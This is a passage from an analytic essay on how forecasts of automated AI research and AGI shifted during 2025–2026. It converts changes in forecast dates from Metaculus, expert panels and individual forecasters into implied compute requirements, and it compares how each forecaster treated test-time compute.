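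Results from everyday work are weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is fairly close to the benchmark trend, but it was much shorter than the horizon on benchmarks.

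At 80% success, the same curves show almost no growth in the time horizon, from about 13 minutes to 16. This result is only suggestive, because it extends the curves far below the shortest tasks in the data. However, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam concludes that these forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. His criticism applies directly to the AI Futures Model's horizon method, which uses the 80% level.

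Redwood Research found a gap in the other direction. Horizons on big software tasks with easily checked results seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though the author had expected them to be only four times as long. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, so the choice of tasks can change a requirement based on horizons as much as the speed-up of 2024 did.

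METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is much closer to choosing experiments than to writing code, so a compute requirement inferred from time horizons on coding tasks may be far too low for fully automating AI research.

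## Dated forecasts by individuals, panels and platforms

Crox and the AI Futures Project published enough of their calculations for readers to work out a compute requirement. Most forecasters who responded to o1 and o3 published only a date, or the probability that AI would reach some milestone by a date. To derive a compute requirement from such a forecast, readers have to assume how fast effective compute grows.

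### From a date to a requirement

A compute-based forecaster calculates the date from

years to the milestone = log(requirement ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Readers can infer a change in a forecaster's estimate of the compute needed from a change in the forecast date. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a forecaster moves a date one year closer without changing anything else, that estimate must have fallen tenfold.

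An earlier forecast date implies a lower compute requirement only if nothing else changed. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster moves a date from July 2032 to July 2031, which cuts the wait from seven and a half years to six and a half. A tenfold lower requirement would explain the move, but so would a tenfold higher estimate of present effective compute. So would effective compute growing 14x a year instead of 10x, for instance because spending on training nearly tripled each year instead of doubling. Without the forecaster's reasons, readers can't tell which of these explains the move.

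How much compute growth one year represents is also uncertain. At Davidson's average of half an order of magnitude a year, it is only a factor of 3.2. Growth may also slow over time, as Benjamin Todd argues in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and revised in October 2026. Todd defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He warns that a shortage of chip-making machines could limit growth in physical compute to about 50% a year from 2029, compared with three- to fivefold recently. If algorithms still improved 3x a year, effective compute would grow about 4.5x. Moving a forecast from 2034 to 2033 would then imply a much smaller change in the compute requirement than moving one from 2028 to 2027.

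### Metaculus, Manifold and an expert panel

Metaculus pools its users' forecasts, and Manifold lets users bet play money on outcomes. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, checked both in January 2025 for *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. Metaculus's "Strong AGI" median had dropped by a year to mid-2031 when OpenAI announced o3, but it had moved between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. Manifold's "AGI When?" market had dropped from 2030 to 2029, but it had also been fluctuating. Kidd concluded that timelines were "largely unchanged, but might be a year closer". He suggested that forecasters had partly expected the performance gain, since chain of thought was not new.

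With growth of about tenfold a year, a tenfold gain should save one year. The drop was therefore a reasonable size for forecasters who had expected none of the gain. But it was no larger than the medians' usual movements, so its size is weak evidence that o3 caused it.

The Metaculus question asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, warns that its definition may mix robotic abilities with cognitive ones. If so, slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI had already automated AI research. The medians for the start of 2025 and a year later come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, and the July 2026 figure comes from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions.

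| Date of forecast | Median for the first general AI system | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |

Converted at tenfold growth, these medians would mean that the compute requirement rose about 200-fold during 2025 and then fell 12-fold in six months. Metaculus users probably did not revise their views on compute that much. They more likely changed their minds about the pace of progress, and some of the movement may come from different people taking part.

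The choice of question affects the forecast date more than any of these shifts. In the same list from July 2026, the date for "weakly general AI" is August 2028, four years before the date for the first general AI system. Neither question is about automated research.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), based on answers its panel gave in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then. The median superforecaster said 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes AI research and many unrelated jobs.

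The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Their date is about 17 years later than the Metaculus median. If compute grew tenfold a year, that gap would equal 17 orders of magnitude of compute, which makes no sense as a disagreement about the requirement. Different definitions and an expected slowdown in growth must explain most of it. The institute has said, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

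### Two cases from early 2025

In *The promise of reasoning models*, written for Epoch AI in early 2025, Matthew Barnett guessed that there was about a 60% chance that AI would surpass the top human mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. To meet his test, an AI would have 30 days to prove or disprove an arbitrary mathematical statement, and would have to succeed more often than any individual mathematician given the same time. But he did not expect reasoning models to automate AI research from end to end in the next few years, because much of the work needs feedback from experiments.

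This pair of predictions, one for mathematics and one for automated research, is more informative about compute requirements than a single date. Faster growth in effective compute would bring both milestones closer, so a forecaster who moves only the mathematics date earlier must think that reinforcement learning lowered the compute needed for problems whose solutions are easy to check, but did little to lower the compute needed for research.

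AI progress in mathematics has been about as fast as Barnett expected, or faster. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026, and that OpenAI claimed solutions to over 100 open problems. These results don't yet show success on arbitrary statements, because a list of solved problems leaves out how often the model failed. It is too early to judge his prediction about research, because the few years it covers are not over.

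Todd's original case was more bullish. He counted four sources of progress: larger pre-training runs, reasoning training, longer thinking, and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory and tools. Effective compute for pre-training was growing about 12x a year, enough for a model in 2028 to have 300,000 times as much as GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected this growth to slow around 2030 as money, chips, electricity and trained researchers ran short. At the time, he thought it about equally likely that AI would be contributing to research by then or that progress would slow.

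The 300,000-fold figure describes supply, and Todd doesn't estimate how much compute AGI or automated research needs. His date depends mostly on when the inputs stop growing quickly. Reasoning models strengthened his case by adding a source of progress just as pre-training seemed to slow. They also eased the shortage of training text, because developers could train on reasoning traces. Todd took the low cost of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning as a sign that companies could scale this kind of training much further.

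### Why the enthusiasm faded

In his account of 2025, Wiblin gives several reasons why forecasters then moved their dates later. People in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to tasks without clear answers, as earlier training to follow instructions had done. By his account, it mostly didn't. Reasoning models became far better at logic and programming but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told him that this had lengthened their timeline because it seemed to rule out one route to very rapid progress.

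Of Wiblin's reasons, this one bears most directly on the compute requirement. A forecaster who had lowered their estimate in January because skills seemed likely to transfer should have partly reversed that change.

His next two reasons concern growth. Drawing on Ord, he attributes more than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models to longer thinking. Developers could go from almost no thinking time to about a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to give ordinary questions ten or 100 minutes, or to increase reinforcement learning another thousandfold. Both gains therefore looked like jumps that developers couldn't soon repeat, which delays the date even if the compute requirement stays the same. The writer Gwern had already suggested, in one of the first comments on Kidd's post, that without real transfer to distant tasks, o1's training might turn out to be "one weird trick"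 that raised benchmark scores once.

Wiblin also raised older doubts that had little to do with reasoning models. He said that AI systems didn't learn on the job as new employees do, and that AI companies need much more than software engineering. He would have been "pretty shocked" if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but he found it imaginable in 2028 and plausible from 2029 or 2030. He was also unsure of his whole explanation, since companies had repeatedly found something new to scale when an old method stopped producing gains.

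He says the forecast dates have moved later than they were before reasoning models. The Metaculus median of November 2033 doesn't clearly support this, because it is still within the range of 2031 to 2033 that Kidd gave for the period since March 2023.

### Greenblatt's reading of GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts concern automated AI research itself, and he updated them several times. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of full automation from 25% to about 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. The earlier figures date from the start of 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3, so they don't show what he thought before reasoning models.

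If Greenblatt's new probability rises evenly between the two dates, it reaches 25% about 16 months later than before and 50% about eight months later. If compute grows tenfold a year, those delays would correspond to a requirement about 20 times higher at the 25% point and five times higher at the median. Greenblatt gives a different reason for the change: progress had been slower than he thought it might be. He had seen a reasonable case that much more reinforcement learning and successful large training runs would bring models to eight-hour tasks by then. Instead, METR's time horizons had grown only somewhat faster than their historical rate, and a single jump at o3's release could explain the difference.

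Pre-training also seemed to him to be giving weaker returns than it once had, because several companies had by then trained models with much more compute than GPT-4 and none had produced a very large jump. GPT-5 probably didn't have a much better pre-trained base than its predecessors, which he took as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning. He thought reinforcement learning might also give diminishing returns on a fixed base model, though its record was too short to tell. Weaker returns on both would mean that a given ability takes more compute than earlier trends implied, which is a reason to raise estimates of the compute needed for automated AI research, although he didn't present it as one.

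GPT-5 was a poor test of pre-training, however, because OpenAI had very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that OpenAI wanted a model that was cheap to serve. Later evidence also suggests that larger pre-training runs still improve models. According to Todd's revised article, Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the trend in 2026, and the leading explanation is a significantly larger pre-training run.

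Greenblatt expected AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He estimated that fully automating research engineering would take roughly two more years, and the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. Better results on programming tasks would directly shorten only the first of these three periods.

### The reversal in 2026

Writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%. His forecast for that milestone and date had gone from 25% to 15% and then to almost 30% in about 15 months. The last change followed strong results on very large software tasks that are easy to check.

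A faster trend in task length explains only part of the shift. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update, a reader calculated that the recent trend would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability in February 2029. That was only six months earlier than in the GPT-5 post, yet the median forecast for full automation had moved two years earlier. The forecaster replied that he now expected faster progress.

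Wiblin's explanation of the gloom was out of date almost as soon as he recorded it. In a February postscript, 80,000 Hours reported that experts were shortening their timelines again, after Anthropic and OpenAI released much better programming models on the same day and Claude Code spread among programmers. The postscript leaves open whether the technology was improving faster or steady progress had simply made the models good enough for companies to find wide use worthwhile.

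It also corrects the earlier account. Several researchers had objected that reinforcement learning mainly raised the limit on what models could do at all. Lifland's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 supports this.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) traces the change of mood to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Programmers found that it could finish substantial projects alone, although Wiblin had seen no progress on learning from experience, which sceptics had said was necessary. The best explanation he knew of was that more data, compute and reinforcement learning had made errors at each step rare enough for long tasks to succeed. He also cites new evidence that inference scaling "wasn't as big as believed", which removes part of his reason for expecting a slowdown.

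These were reasoning models, but the change came more than a year after o1. Wiblin had argued in January that any success with agents would come from training specifically on agents' tasks, not from skills carried over from mathematics. If he was right, the shorter timelines forecast in 2026 owe more to that later training than to the original discovery.

In his revised odds, Todd gives about 40% to transformative AI within the next few years if there is no major pause, 30% to a slower path that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Progress in mathematics has been far faster than he expected. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he now considers the benchmark saturated. His odds hardly reflect the excitement over such progress, perhaps partly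 because most jobs consist of messier work. He also notes that reinforcement learning now makes up most of training compute, the point at which Josh You expected its growth to slow.

### How they counted test-time compute

| Forecaster | Compute in the forecast | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Manifold | None in the median dates | Neither |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None in the median dates | Neither |
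| Kidd | No estimate of a requirement | Substitute for model size, and a cost |
| Epoch AI (Barnett) | Growth of reinforcement learning, with wider trends unchanged | Substitute, and a cost |
| 80,000 Hours (Todd) | Growth of 12x a year, and about 2e28 FLOP for a run in 2028 | Substitute, and a cost |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Returns to pre-training and reinforcement learning, without figures | Neither, apart from a footnote |
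| Wiblin | Too few chips to repeat the first gains | Mainly a cost |

Kidd took the cost most seriously. OpenAI's o3 had needed about $3,000 for a single task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and he expected frontier models to cost about 1,000 times more to run than people had assumed. Holden Karnofsky had argued earlier that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Kidd's multiplier would reduce that to several hundred thousand. But Wiblin reports that the price fell 400-fold in a year, at least on ARC-AGI, where OpenAI matched its earlier result for $11 a question instead of $4,500.

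Barnett guessed that the balance between compute used for customers and compute used inside the company would stay about the same. Long thinking makes it worthwhile to use more for customers, but training on the results makes it worthwhile to use more internally, and he thought the two effects would roughly cancel. He acknowledged that there was little data on reasoning models to support this.

Todd makes the strongest claim for substitution. He writes that a customer could pay 100,000 times more to get abilities that would otherwise be two years away. He cites Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates, in which thinking 100,000 times longer could replace up to 1,000 times the training compute. But they limited this to tasks where answers are easy to check and a model can make many attempts with little compute. Mathematics can meet these conditions. According to OpenAI, its models generated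 over 100 billion tokens while solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

For most other language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson's tenfold saving equals only 11 months of growth at 12x a year, so Todd's figure of two years is probably too high for work such as choosing experiments.
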